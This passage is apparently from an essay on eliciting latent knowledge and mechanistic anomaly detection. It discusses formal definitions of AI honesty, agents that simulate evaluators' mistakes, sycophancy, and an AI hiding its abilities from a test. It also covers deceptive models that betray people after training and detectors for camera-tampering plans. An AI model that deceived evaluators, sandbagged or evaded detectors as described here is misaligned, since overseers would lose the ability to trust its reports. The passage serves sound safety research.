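The sceptic can reply that the successes so far come from predictors that the breaker made easy to understand. Christiano and colleagues work out one such predictor in detail for the Game of Life. On its grid, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells are dead at the next step.

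The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They have inferred objects from these counts, including one they call D, which has size 5 and moves diagonally. If a D is at (4, 10) at time 30, they expect it to be at (5, 11) at time 34. A D is in fact a particular pattern of five live cells.

The predictor encodes the rules, and its internal state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. The direct translator works out the probability that a D is at a certain place and time by looking up the cell pattern for D and adding up the probabilities of all the histories that contain that pattern there.

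For example, suppose the predictor assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three histories. Only the first has the pattern in the right place, so the direct translator answers 0.5. In the second, some debris produces the same counts as a D. People who saw the counts from the first or second history would be 90% sure there was a D, and people who saw the counts from the third would be sure there wasn't. The human simulator therefore answers $0.9\times(0.5+0.3)=0.72$.

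The direct translator's answer is clearly right, even though the predictor may have no variable for D. A simple rule connects cells to objects, and the pattern does everything people expect of a D.

That doesn't make the direct translator easy to train. If the objects are large, it has to store every cell of each pattern, and training could favour the simpler human simulator. So an instance of ELK can be well-posed and still be hard.

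### Predictors with nothing like a diamond

Suppose another predictor of the same world tracks neither cells nor objects. It has thousands of numbers, each of which depends on the counts in every block, and it combines them to make excellent forecasts. Two different combinations of these numbers correlate equally well with the presence of a D almost everywhere. They differ only when a D passes through debris, where the counts don't show which is right. Both combinations contribute to the forecasts. It is hard to say which of them a direct translator should read, or whether there is a direct translator at all.

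Christiano and colleagues worry less about an AI that represents the world in terms of atoms, or of physics unknown to us, than about "messy" mismatches in which people would not recognise the AI's variables as abstractions of any kind. The familiar variables might also remain in a model but change their meaning, which could be worse than losing them because people might not notice.

They hope the right translation would still be recognisable. If aliens simulating our universe gave us their code, we might need years to find the parts that correspond to tables and people, but once we found them the match might be obvious. But they aren't satisfied with this hope, and want to describe how people would recognise a correct match for any model.

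A predictor can also combine different methods. One proposal in the contest was to train a series of increasingly capable predictors and adjust the reporter slightly each time to keep it honest. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor might begin to average two very different methods, such as tracking cells and tracking whole objects. To stay honest, the reporter would immediately need a complete second translation, and it may be easier to add a human simulator for the new method instead. Whether the resulting reporter was honest could then depend on how the predictor represented a fact.

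Mixing can also make it unclear what there is to report. If one method gives a 90% chance of a D and the other gives 20%, weighting them equally produces a forecast based on 55%. That figure might be the predictor's degree of belief, or only an average of two estimates that it never reconciles.

The extreme case is a lookup table that lists a video for every possible input and computes nothing about the world. *Implications of automated ontology identification* uses this case to show that a translation method must assume something about the predictor. A complete table is physically impossible, since a vault with 1,000 on-off actuators has $2^{1000}$ (about $10^{301}$) possible settings. But the case still shows that accurate forecasts alone don't guarantee that a predictor contains anything to translate.

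The post therefore requires the predictor to do "useful computation", meaning that some simple function of its intermediate values never wrongly answers "yes" to the question and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people can't check. The post doesn't define "simple". If the standard is loose, the function may do most of the computation itself, and if it is strict, few predictors may qualify. The same difficulty arose earlier in choosing a reader.

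Christiano and colleagues put off such cases. They say in a footnote that if they could solve ELK where the right translation is clear, they could try to construct a different kind of counterexample, in which "it wasn't even clear what the reporter should do". This order is sensible, because a better definition won't fix a strategy that fails in the Game of Life. But solving the clear cases would not yet solve ELK for every predictor.

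### Unclear questions and unclear knowledge

Sometimes the question itself is unclear, rather than what the predictor knows. Suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06. Whether it is still the same chair is debatable, but Christiano and colleagues point out that it would be plainly wrong to say it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They care less about whether we call it the same chair than about why things look normal.

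Their example of miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, is similar. If ten people catch flu at a party, and their only explanation for such clusters is miasma, an AI that knows about viruses might reasonably tell them that miasma was present. It should not tell them this if someone poisoned the guests instead. The human concept is wrong about the mechanism, but in the first case it still tracks something real.

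*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that clear answers to clear questions may be enough to use AI safely. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI does not need to decide borderline cases.

The post *Implications of automated ontology identification* assumes that the question has a true answer in every case under consideration. It also supposes that a method can always answer at least one new case without error. People could add that case to the training data and repeat the process, perhaps until the method answered every case correctly. The method would then have learned from a few plain facts how to extend human concepts to wholly unfamiliar situations, which would be odd. The post finds no formal contradiction, but treats the result as a reason to doubt that such a method exists. One reader replied that a reporter could simply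 say "ambiguous" in borderline cases.

The reader objects that a true answer need not exist in every case. A planner could choose only plans for which the reporter clearly answers "yes, the diamond is safe".

The reply is that ambiguous cases may themselves be hard to recognise. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. The same operation would not harm a diamond. To identify which changes make "healthy" or "safe" misleading, the reporter would need a lot of information about what people want from dogs and diamonds.

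This dispute is about what people mean by their questions. Answering "ambiguous" doesn't help in the same way when the diamond is clearly gone but it is unclear whether the predictor knows that.

### Whether "diamond" must be a natural abstraction

ELK sets no limit on how alien the predictor can be, but it assumes that the predictor knows about the diamond and finds this knowledge useful. This seems to imply that "diamond" must be a natural abstraction for both people and the predictor, meaning a concept that very different learners would find simple and useful. Otherwise, the argument goes, ELK is unsolvable, because no feature that people could recognise would distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator unless people already knew everything the predictor knew.

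The argument is right that the predictor and the people must have something in common, but the Game of Life shows that it needn't be a concept. A predictor that tracks every cell can work without the concept of a D. The translation is still straightforward, because whether a D is present is a simple function of what the predictor represents.

A stricter version of the argument requires the concept to be useful to both sides for roughly the same reasons. A harbour pilot might follow a ship by radar while an insurance clerk follows it through port records. Radar is useful because ships move continuously, and the records are useful because they also list cargo and owners. The pilot and the clerk reason differently and make different mistakes, but they can still disagree about whether the ship is in Rotterdam, and one of them will be right. They share the ship and its effects, though this may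 not be enough for a full translation. If the ship sinks between ports, the clerk's records may show nothing unusual for days.

In the discussion of ARC's announcement of the report, one participant says such a partial translation would cover most strange states of the world but leave out some details that matter for prediction, which would look like surprising noise to people. The participant thinks it can still be unambiguous which thing in the world people mean by "the diamond".

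The word "unsolvable" also covers two situations. In the first, there is a right translation, but people have no way to recognise it. ELK would then be well-posed for that predictor but perhaps impossible, and better ways of checking translations might help. In the second, several equally good translations put the diamond in different places, so there is no right translation to find and better checks would not help.

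The argument also assumes that the predictor is fixed. The formal problem lets the builder change the predictor's architecture and training, within limits on resources and performance. The builder could use this to get a predictor that represents the diamond in a way people can understand. This would fail only if every predictor that performed well enough were too alien to translate, which is a much stronger assumption than that some are.

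### What remains well-posed

Whether a given strategy has a clear counterexample is a well-posed question, even if the sceptics are right about many predictors. The search for a strategy with no clear counterexamples is also well-posed, except in cases where people disagree about which definitions are admissible. The demand for honest reports from *every* predictor is not currently well-posed. It would become well-posed if someone found a definition that covered severe mismatches, or showed that training never produces them.

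Under the narrower goal, the search may still go ahead with a plan that loses the diamond. Suppose a predictor with a severe mismatch uses some information about the theft, but no definition clearly favours one translation of that information. A human simulator attached to this predictor will say that the diamond is safe. Since it isn't clear that the predictor knows otherwise, this answer doesn't count as a failure.

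## What a definition by stipulation settles

Mathematicians often take an everyday word, such as "continuous", and give it an exact meaning. Researchers could do the same with "believes" instead of waiting for philosophers to agree. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues stipulated what an agent's beliefs are, defined an honest answer in terms of them, and proved theorems about when training produces honest answers. These theorems show how much of the trouble with ELK came from the missing definition.

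### A weather reporter as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of variable. A decision variable stands for the agent's choice. It has no fixed probabilities, because the agent's policy (its rule for choosing) supplies them. The arrows into it show what the agent can observe. A utility variable is the agent's score. The other variables are chance variables, which work as they do in an ordinary Bayes net.

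Their example is a weather reporter who, in a simple version, sees a radar reading for a distant town and says whether it is raining or dry there. One arrow runs from the weather to the radar and another from the radar to the answer. Arrows also run from the weather and the answer to the utility, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

Each agent has two such diagrams. $M^*$ describes the environment as it really is, and $M^A$ describes it as the agent takes it to be. Suppose it rains in the town 30% of the time and the radar is right 90% of the time. When the radar shows rain, the probability of rain in $M^*$ is $0.27/(0.27+0.07)$, or about 0.79. A reporter with an accurate $M^A$ also arrives at 0.79. Another reporter wrongly thinks the radar is broken, so its $M^A$ has no arrow from the weather to the radar. It still puts the chance of rain at 0.3.

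### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer $D$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $D=Y$. By the formula given earlier, it is honest if $M^A$ gives no other value a higher probability, that is, if it is the agent's best guess. The suspicious reporter's honest answer, "dry", is false if it is raining. The accurate reporter's honest answer, "raining", is false if it is dry and the radar is wrong. Friedl and colleagues give a similar pair of football referees. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and is misled by a rare mistake because he lacks information. The other has a bad model of the world, in which perfectly reliable linesmen may have taken bribes.

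Friedl and colleagues recognise that honesty would need a different definition for questions that ask for a probability or an expected value. They chose the best guess partly because language models mostly make plain assertions. As a result, an agent's honest answers can contradict each other. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.4, fog 0.35 and sunshine 0.25. It honestly answers "rain" when asked what the weather is, but "no" when asked whether it is raining. In the vault, an agent that is 51% sure the diamond is safe would honestly answer "safe", though the owners might well want to know that it sees a 49% chance that the diamond isn't safe.

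### When honesty and truth coincide

For an agent that knows enough and reasons well enough, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. To know enough, the agent must have observations that settle the question, so that one answer has probability 1 in $M^*$. Even a radar that is right 99.9% of the time doesn't meet this condition. To reason well enough, the agent must keep its regret, the expected score it loses compared with the best policy, below some threshold under a large set of changes to its environment.

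The proof builds on an earlier result. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent with low regret under enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. We can see why with the radar. Suppose we tell a perfect reporter that a fault now reverses a fraction $p$ of the radar's readings. When the radar shows rain, "raining" remains the best answer as long as the radar is still right more than 70% of the time, which holds until $p$ reaches 0.25. If the radar had originally been right only 80% of the time, the best answer would have switched at about 0.17. So if we know how often it rains, we can work out how accurate the radar is from the value of $p$ at which the reporter changes its answer. The proof that general agents contain world models uses switching points in much the same way.

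If the agent is slightly imperfect, the probabilities we recover from its policy are slightly wrong, and for small regret the maximum error grows in proportion to the regret. Friedl and colleagues work out how this error affects the probability the agent gives to the fact in question. The true value has probability 1 in $M^*$, so if the error is below one half, the agent gives the true value a probability above one half, and its best guess is right.

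These theorems also require that the best policy depend on what the environment is like, and that the agent's decision affect its score only directly, not by changing other things the score depends on. A weather reporter meets the second condition because its reports don't change the weather. A vault reporter whose answers decide which plans go ahead may violate it, by affecting what happens to the diamond. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension to decisions with such effects. Richens and Everitt's theorem for perfect agents also recovers only the variables that influence the score, since an agent can perform perfectly without knowing facts that never affect its score.

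### An evaluator with predictable mistakes

If developers could always reward true answers, even an agent with a bad model of the world would have a reason to be honest. The suspicious reporter expects a score of 0.7 from "dry" and 0.3 from "raining", so it expects to score higher by saying what it believes. But developers can reward only answers that they or another evaluator judge to be true.

Friedl and colleagues therefore add a variable for the evaluator's judgement, and the agent scores 1 when its answer matches this judgement. They count a mistake as learnable if, given the agent's observations, the best guess about the evaluator's judgement differs from the best guess about the fact.

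Suppose the evaluator decides whether it rained by checking if a window is wet. On 10 days out of 100, the weather is dry but a sprinkler wets the window, and the reporter can see the sprinkler. The reporter scores 90 if it reports the weather and 100 if it reports what the evaluator will conclude. If the evaluator instead misread a gauge on 10 random days, an honest reporter would still score 90, but no reporter could score higher by predicting the mistakes.

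This is the reasoning behind the theorem that every fully capable agent simulates an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes in training. A fully capable agent, by definition, gets the best possible score in every training environment, so it has to reproduce the evaluator's mistakes. By the earlier theorem, its model of the world is accurate enough for it to believe something other than these answers, so they are dishonest and not just wrong.

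Real training stops short of the best possible score, so models need not copy every mistake in their training labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some, but not all, of the errors in them. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, is a typical error that models pick up, because agreeing is a simple habit that often earns a good score.

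### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

Friedl and colleagues imagine an evaluator who is always right during training. The evaluator is an engineer, and an agent learns from the engineer's verdicts to say whether computer code is correct. The engineer would still miss some subtle faults in code written to deceive.

The proof compares the goal of saying whether the code is correct with the goal of saying what the engineer would conclude. The same policies are best for both goals throughout training. So an agent with an accurate model of the world could always pursue the second goal and do perfectly in training. If the training strategy might produce any agent that does perfectly, it might produce this one, which will approve deceptive code it believes is faulty.

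The theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately once we assume that the strategy is indifferent between these agents. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a strategy is to produce the simulator, and it doesn't rule out strategies that give developers a reason to expect the honest agent. Penalising complicated reporters was an attempt to provide such a reason, though the breaker had a response. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to give feedback on what happens inside the agent.

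The argument also hardly depends on the meaning of "believes". We can replace "honest" with "truthful" throughout, because when the evaluator is wrong, the simulator's answers are false as well as insincere. Someone who denies that anything has beliefs must still accept that feedback on answers alone may produce a system that misleads people where they can't check. Neither making the definition precise nor attacking it solves this problem.

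### Simulating a better evaluator

If training tends to produce a simulator, developers could try to change whom it simulates. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, each training example comes with a description of the evaluator. After training, the developers describe an ideal evaluator instead. An agent that simulated this evaluator correctly would tell the truth.

In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, saying so scored 1 and agreeing scored between 0.5 and 1.5. A label indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then tested the model with a label that had not appeared in training, for an evaluator who could not be swayed. The model approved wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels.

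This is encouraging, but the 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and in three of them the model never learned to follow the label. Correcting the user also scored higher than agreeing in about half of the relevant training examples, so the model had seen plenty of evaluators who preferred the truth. With the vault, people might have no examples in which an evaluator detects the best tricks. The impossibility theorem also still applies, because an agent that simulates whichever evaluator the label describes can do just as well in training as one that falls back on a familiar evaluator when the description is new.

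Economists use a different method to elicit private information, called mechanism design. They arrange rewards so that people benefit from revealing it. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, extend this approach to AI agents whose preferences and abilities nobody knows. They assume that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one, and apply their framework to cases such as an agent that pretends to be less capable than it is.

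Friedl and colleagues distinguish mechanism design from ELK. An auction works because the auctioneer actually hands over the object and the bidder's preferences stay the same. A solution to ELK has to shape the agent's preferences in training, so that it later answers honestly even when it gets no reward.

### What the stipulation says about belief

In an appendix, Friedl and colleagues take no side between representational and dispositional theories of belief, and they avoid claiming that AI systems have minds or consciousness. They say that highly capable agents can be understood as representing the world internally, "either implicitly or explicitly".

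That phrase is compatible with both sides of the dispute. The two vault predictors, which reach the same forecasts through different computations, have the same $M^A$ if we work it out from behaviour, but not if it has to describe what each one computes. Richens and Everitt prove that the agent's *policy* is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. This is a fact about the agent's choices in many different environments, so it doesn't decide between the two readings.

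An AI's behaviour in a few environments may not be enough to determine which internal model it has. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a similar definition, on which an AI's belief is a probabilistic statement derived from its internal model. It gives the example of an AI that helps patients with treatment for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, and constructs a second internal model that the AI might have instead. The formula for honesty gives a definite answer once we have $M^A$, but we still have to establish which model that is.

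Under the formula, the agent also knows everything its model implies, including things it can't work out. In the earlier public-key encryption example, the only honest answer would be the original message, which the agent may have no practical way to find. Friedl and colleagues say honesty is always attainable, even for agents with limited knowledge, but this isn't true for agents with limited computation.

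### Questions about variables the agent doesn't have

The formula applies only if $Y$ is a variable in the agent's model. Friedl and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that $M^A$ and $M^*$ contain the same variables, so an agent can misjudge how the weather affects the radar but can't lack the concept of weather. They also assume that each question refers unambiguously to one of these variables, in a language the developers and the agent share, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes.

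These assumptions set aside what ARC called the core difficulty of ELK, and Friedl and colleagues leave open what honesty would mean for a variable that the agent's model lacks. The formula doesn't apply, because without $Y$ in the model there are no probabilities to compare. We could add a translation from the agent's variables to ours. Suppose the vault predictor has a variable with three values, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. If only the first value translates to the diamond being in the room, the honest answer is "gone", with a probability of 0.6. If the first two values do, the honest answer is "in the room", with a probability of 0.75. If both translations fit equally well, the definition doesn't settle which answer is honest.

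Friedl and colleagues hope that later work can relax the assumption by using the framework in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025). The framework gives each participant its own diagram and beliefs about the other participants' diagrams. In the main example, a person tests whether an AI reports its abilities honestly, while the AI thinks it is being tested for dangerous abilities. The person can see directly how capable the AI is, but the AI's diagram has no arrow representing this, so the AI expects to gain by hiding its abilities.

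The newer framework would also allow a more realistic evaluator, one with mistaken ideas about the world. Friedl and colleagues assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and goes wrong only for lack of information, an assumption they admit is too optimistic.

But in the example of Foxabbott and colleagues, the person and the AI both have a variable for the AI's capability, and they disagree only about who can see it and what the test is for. A predictor with no variable for the diamond poses a different problem. We could describe the mismatch by giving the predictor its own diagram, but we would still have to say what in that diagram an answer about the diamond should match before we could call the answer honest.

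## Replacing knowledge with the detection of anomalies

Researchers could stop asking an alien predictor about the diamond if nobody can say what inside the predictor a correct answer should match. They could instead use mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produces for a different internal reason than it did on trusted data. When the predictor forecasts that a plan will lead to a video of the diamond, a detector checks whether the forecast arose in the usual way, and people reject the plan if it didn't. Within a year of the 2021 report, ARC had moved almost all of its work on ELK to this approach.

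### Seeing a diamond for the usual reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes how this would work in the vault. Researchers first collect trusted cases, in which they are confident that the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. Next, they look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in these cases. The explanation should cover why millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, why cameras at different angles agree, and why the stone looks the same from one frame to the next. Finally, when the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, they test whether the same explanation covers that forecast.

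The explanation has to come from the predictor's weights and inputs. "Training made the predictor accurate" isn't enough, because it applies equally to an accurate forecast of a fake. One predictor might assume that objects persist, while another might simulate atoms and light, so that persistence follows from complicated physics. Researchers wouldn't have to translate either predictor into human terms, as long as they could find the explanation and apply it. This makes the approach attractive to anyone who doubts that a correct translation exists.

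Suppose we explain a diamond's unchanging image on camera by saying that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Then a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms changed, and the image now stays the same only because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. The explanation would fail even if the replica had every atom in the right place. A diamond normally keeps its structure because its atoms withstand small disturbances, but here the robber engineered a huge disturbance to leave the structure unchanged. ARC suggests that if an action keeps the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could plausibly define that action as not stealing it.

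In the abstract version, a function $f$ gives a number for each input $x$, such as the predictor's probability that the camera will show a diamond. Let $E[f]$ be the average of $f$ over the trusted data, and let $x^*$ be a new input. Researchers want to know how much of the difference

$$f(x^*)-E[f]$$

comes from the reasons that explain why $f$ varies on the trusted data.

For example, suppose this probability averages 0.70 on trusted data and varies mainly with the strength of the locks and the speed of the guard. A new plan leaves the door unlocked and sends the guard home. Based on the trusted data, those two choices should lower the probability by 0.30, to 0.40, but it is 0.95. Something else must have raised it by 0.55, and a detector can flag the plan for that unexplained increase even if nobody knows that a screen caused it.

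The detector should raise an alarm when a model processes an ordinary-looking input in a strange way, but not when it processes a strange input in the normal way.

### Leaving out the bad reasons

The explanation of the trusted data may include tampering even if nobody tampered with a camera in those cases. The predictor may have given tampering a small probability, and a full explanation of its forecasts would include that. ARC therefore proposes to test new cases against parts of the explanation as well as the whole.

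People choose a small number $\varepsilon$ that they are confident is larger than the share of the effect due to bad reasons. If the explanation consists of separate reasons with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, a set $S$ of them is "plausibly good" when

$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k.$$

The detector flags a new case if any plausibly good set fails to explain it. Here is an invented example:

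| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of the effect on trusted data |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90.0% |
| A locked door stops the thief | 9.2% |
| A guard dog stops the thief | 0.5% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.3% |

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, we can drop both the dog and the tampering and still explain 99.2% of the effect. The detector then flags any plan that relies on the dog, because it cannot distinguish the dog, a good reason, from the tampering, a bad one. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.4%, we can drop the tampering but not the dog, so the detector flags only the tampering. But people would have to be sure that tampering accounts for less than 0.4% of the effect.

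Real explanations won't divide so neatly. ARC needs their parts to behave roughly like terms in a sum. If someone could build a sub-explanation by picking individual cases to count as good or bad, the test would be useless.

### Whether anything could refute the approach

In the comments on ARC's post, Ramana Kumar objected that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly forecasts a safe-looking diamond and knows that the diamond is not safe, but still makes its forecast for the usual reason. Kumar thought this was impossible, because a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe isn't making its forecast for the usual reason. The approach would then amount to defining "the predictor knows P" as "some mechanistic explanation of its outputs starts from P in its model of the world", and declaring ELK solved.

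Christiano (2022), in the comments on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, replied that the plan could fail in many ways. Researchers might never find a suitable notion of explanation, an efficient way to search for explanations, or a way to avoid constant false alarms. He also described the philosophical claim behind the plan, which is that if every small heuristic argument that explains the model's behaviour in training also covers a new input, the model doesn't know that anything odd is happening. A heuristic argument, in his sense, is reasoning that falls short of proof, for instance because it treats two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

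He offered several ways to test this. One is to look for a model that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms that no heuristic argument can tell apart. Another is to set aside knowledge and look for a model that carries out a coherent, complex plan to tamper with sensors, where no heuristic argument can distinguish this from normal behaviour. In his view, such tampering is what matters in the end, and "know" is "just an intuitive waypoint that we can skip". Once a detector exists, people can also run it on known cases of tampering and see whether it raises an alarm.

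Kumar's three conditions conflict if "knows" *means* that the usual explanation fails, but nobody has to accept that meaning. By the 2021 criteria, a predictor knows about the robber's screen if, among other things, its accurate forecast depends on a feature that tracks the screen. A detector that classified this forecast as normal would fail a standard that its designers hadn't tailored to it. Tampering is an even better test, because whether a robber took the diamond and faked the video doesn't depend on what we say about beliefs.

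So Christiano's reply succeeds against the charge that the approach is true by definition, but it does less well against the weaker charge that nothing could refute the approach *yet*. As long as "explanation" has no definition, a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the right sort of explanation would have distinguished the two mechanisms. Christiano partly concedes this, comparing the situation to a three-step plan whose last step is hard to evaluate before anyone knows how the first one went.

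*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), in which one of ARC's researchers speaks only for himself, says that nobody has yet turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. It lists the method as an optional part of ARC's plan that is mostly on hold. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, calls ARC's work a specific and falsifiable bet on finding explanations of what neural networks do. He puts the chance that this is tractable at less than 50-50, and says ARC has recently spent little time on using explanations to define goals by the causes of what we observe.

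### Primes and impostors

The approach also relies on the claim that whenever two clearly different mechanisms can produce the same output, there is an efficient way to tell which one did. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for counterexamples in number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by taking a smaller number $a$ and dividing $a^n$ by $n$. If the remainder is $a$, then $n$ passes. Primes always pass. Most other numbers fail after a few choices of $a$, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561, which is $3\times 11\times 17$. In the analogy, a prime that passes is like a diamond that appears on camera because it is there, and a Carmichael number is like a successful fake.

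Better tests can expose numbers like 561, which pass the Fermat test without being prime. If $n$ is prime, only the remainders 1 and $n-1$ have squares that leave remainder 1 when divided by $n$. But $67^2$ is 4,489, which is $8\times 561+1$, so 561 can't be prime. The Fermat test already produces 67 as the remainder of $2^{140}$, so someone who knew what to look for could have found the evidence there.

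People had the Fermat test for many years before they had a better one. Similarly, a trained predictor might be able to forecast which plans will keep a diamond on camera, but contain nothing that would let anyone tell whether a plan protects the diamond or tampers with the camera. A search for plans with good videos could then return one that tampers, just as a search for a number that passes the Fermat test and has some other rare property could return a Carmichael number.

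In a sense this predictor doesn't know that anyone will tamper with the camera, so one could say that ELK hasn't failed. ARC doesn't want to rely on this excuse while "knowledge" is so vague, because doing so would make it easy to dismiss any failure we don't understand. The post reports no known definite example of distinct mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. Even so, it gives only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

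Dropping "knows" therefore changes what counts as success. If the predictor contains no information about the tampering, a reporter that doesn't mention it has still succeeded if it is perfectly honest, but an anomaly detector that lets the plan through has failed to protect the diamond.

### Alien concepts again

The approach avoids the word "knows" but needs "explanation" and "normal reason", and a sceptic can ask whether these are any better defined. ARC admitted in 2022 that it had no adequate notion of explanation. In 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" either. It gives a rough guide, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a model does well on 100 random inputs, someone making a mechanistic estimate can't infer from this that it does well on average.

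Kumar also raised an objection closer to the problem of ontology mismatch. We might explain the trusted forecasts by saying that there was a diamond, the cameras worked and the predictor is accurate. A mechanistic explanation would instead describe circuits in the network. Some of these circuits might act like a belief that objects persist, but only on the trusted data. Or the network might use an alien concept that resembles "diamond" without matching it. On a new input, the circuits could still produce the forecast in the usual way after a robber had taken the diamond.

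Christiano doubted that this could happen. He was willing to assume any predictor, however strange, but he wanted a concrete case, even one with fictional physics. The case would have to specify what the robber does to make the diamond appear undisturbed, and what circuit would treat this the same way as a diamond that really is undisturbed.

It is hard to invent one. Suppose the predictor treats an object as the same whenever its appearance changes smoothly, and so forecasts that a diamond on its stand will keep looking like a diamond. This rule forecasts correctly in the trusted cases and after a perfect swap between two frames. But it would also forecast a diamond after a clumsy swap, when the real video would show a lump of glass. To forecast both swaps correctly, the predictor has to take account of what the robber puts on the stand, which it didn't need to do in the trusted cases, and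 a detector could find that difference. The example supports Christiano, though only for predictors that are accurate about many kinds of theft.

Another commenter, Vikrant Varma, raised the case of a model that always reasons about whether to deceive people. That reasoning helps to produce the model's honest outputs in training, so the explanation of those outputs will include it. Christiano answered that in training this reasoning always ends in "tell the truth", so we can replace it with that fixed answer and still explain everything the model did in training. This simpler explanation can't account for a later lie, so the detector flags the lie.

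His answer shows how ARC would deal with rival explanations. When the aim is to find out what a model knows, two equally good translations that disagree about the diamond leave no right answer. In anomaly detection, the detector raises an alarm if *any* acceptable explanation of the trusted data fails to cover the new case, so nobody has to choose between explanations. More rival explanations make false alarms more likely, but people can at least count those. Someone still has to say what counts as an acceptable explanation, and that is much like choosing a class of readers or limiting the complexity of a translation. Some indeterminacy therefore remains, though it is smaller and does less damage.

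### When something new is harmless

Most of the remaining difficulty is in deciding what counts as "normal". A diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops the thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors. ARC warns that if the trusted data contains no attempted thefts, a detector may flag a new defence as readily as it flags tampering.

The commenter Vaniver gave the example of a new cancer drug, which can't cure anyone for the normal reason if no drug has cured that cancer before. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason but needn't *stay healthy* for the normal reason. That seems right, but it means someone has to decide which events must happen for the normal reason. That decision depends on what people want from the drug and the camera, so the model's weights don't determine it.

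David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until January 2025, has written a sequence of posts on the obstacles to ARC's plans, and ARC links to them on its blog. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi doubts that any natural boundary would count this as a normal reason for the diamond to stay in the vault and tampering as an abnormal one. He expects false alarms even when a robber uses an unfamiliar kind of drill. His colleagues thought a false alarm would take something more outlandish, but he wasn't sure the disagreement meant anything, since nobody had an actual algorithm to discuss.

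ARC's proposed remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, both readings look good because the diamond is on its stand. When a robber fakes both readings, the diamond is not their common cause. The detector would look for explanations that account for each reading separately on the new input, then check whether they must also account for the *agreement* between the two. An explanation that includes the new defence does account for the agreement, because it treats the diamond's presence as the cause of both readings. An explanation of the faked readings can leave out the fact that one robber arranged both, so their agreement looks like a coincidence and the detector flags it.

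Matolcsi describes a related idea based on how fragile tampering is. Deleting half the actions in an honest plan may let the thief get away with the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. Deleting half the actions in a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond while another shows an empty stand.

He has several doubts about this. A plan with 50 actions has about $10^{15}$ subsets, although an efficient search might not need to check them all. The AI might also hire people to do the tampering. Carrying out half of a plan to hire them would probably lead to either no tampering or complete tampering, and the camera feeds would be consistent either way. The robber may also be the one who tampers. An honest AI then has to defend every camera, and deleting half its actions leaves half the cameras exposed, so the detector would flag the honest plan. According to Matolcsi,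 ARC accepts that it has no solution to this last case.

He is also unsure whether a deceptive model would look abnormal. If it behaves well in training to gain power later, and then betrays people to gain power, one could say that its reason never changed. Described more narrowly, its reason changed from "this answer is true" to "this answer helps me". ARC's method would use the narrower description whenever it is enough to explain the training data. That would catch the betrayal, but it would also make the nanobot defence look abnormal. I don't see anything in the notion of a reason that would make the detector use a narrow description for the betrayal and a broad one for the nanobot defence.

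One version of the problem avoids these questions. Suppose people have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't, both trained for the same task. An anomaly is then a case in which the fast model does something the slow one wouldn't, and the detector has to find such cases without running the slow model. This problem is well defined, but Matolcsi thinks it may be hopeless. His example pairs a slow chess program that searches every line of play with a fast neural network that often picks the same moves. He can't imagine how to match the network's activations to steps in the search, or how to use such a match to notice when the network plays badly on purpose.

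### Tests on real models

Researchers don't yet have a definition of "explanation", so they use simpler measures of whether a model is working in its usual way. They test these measures on models known to have a second way of working.

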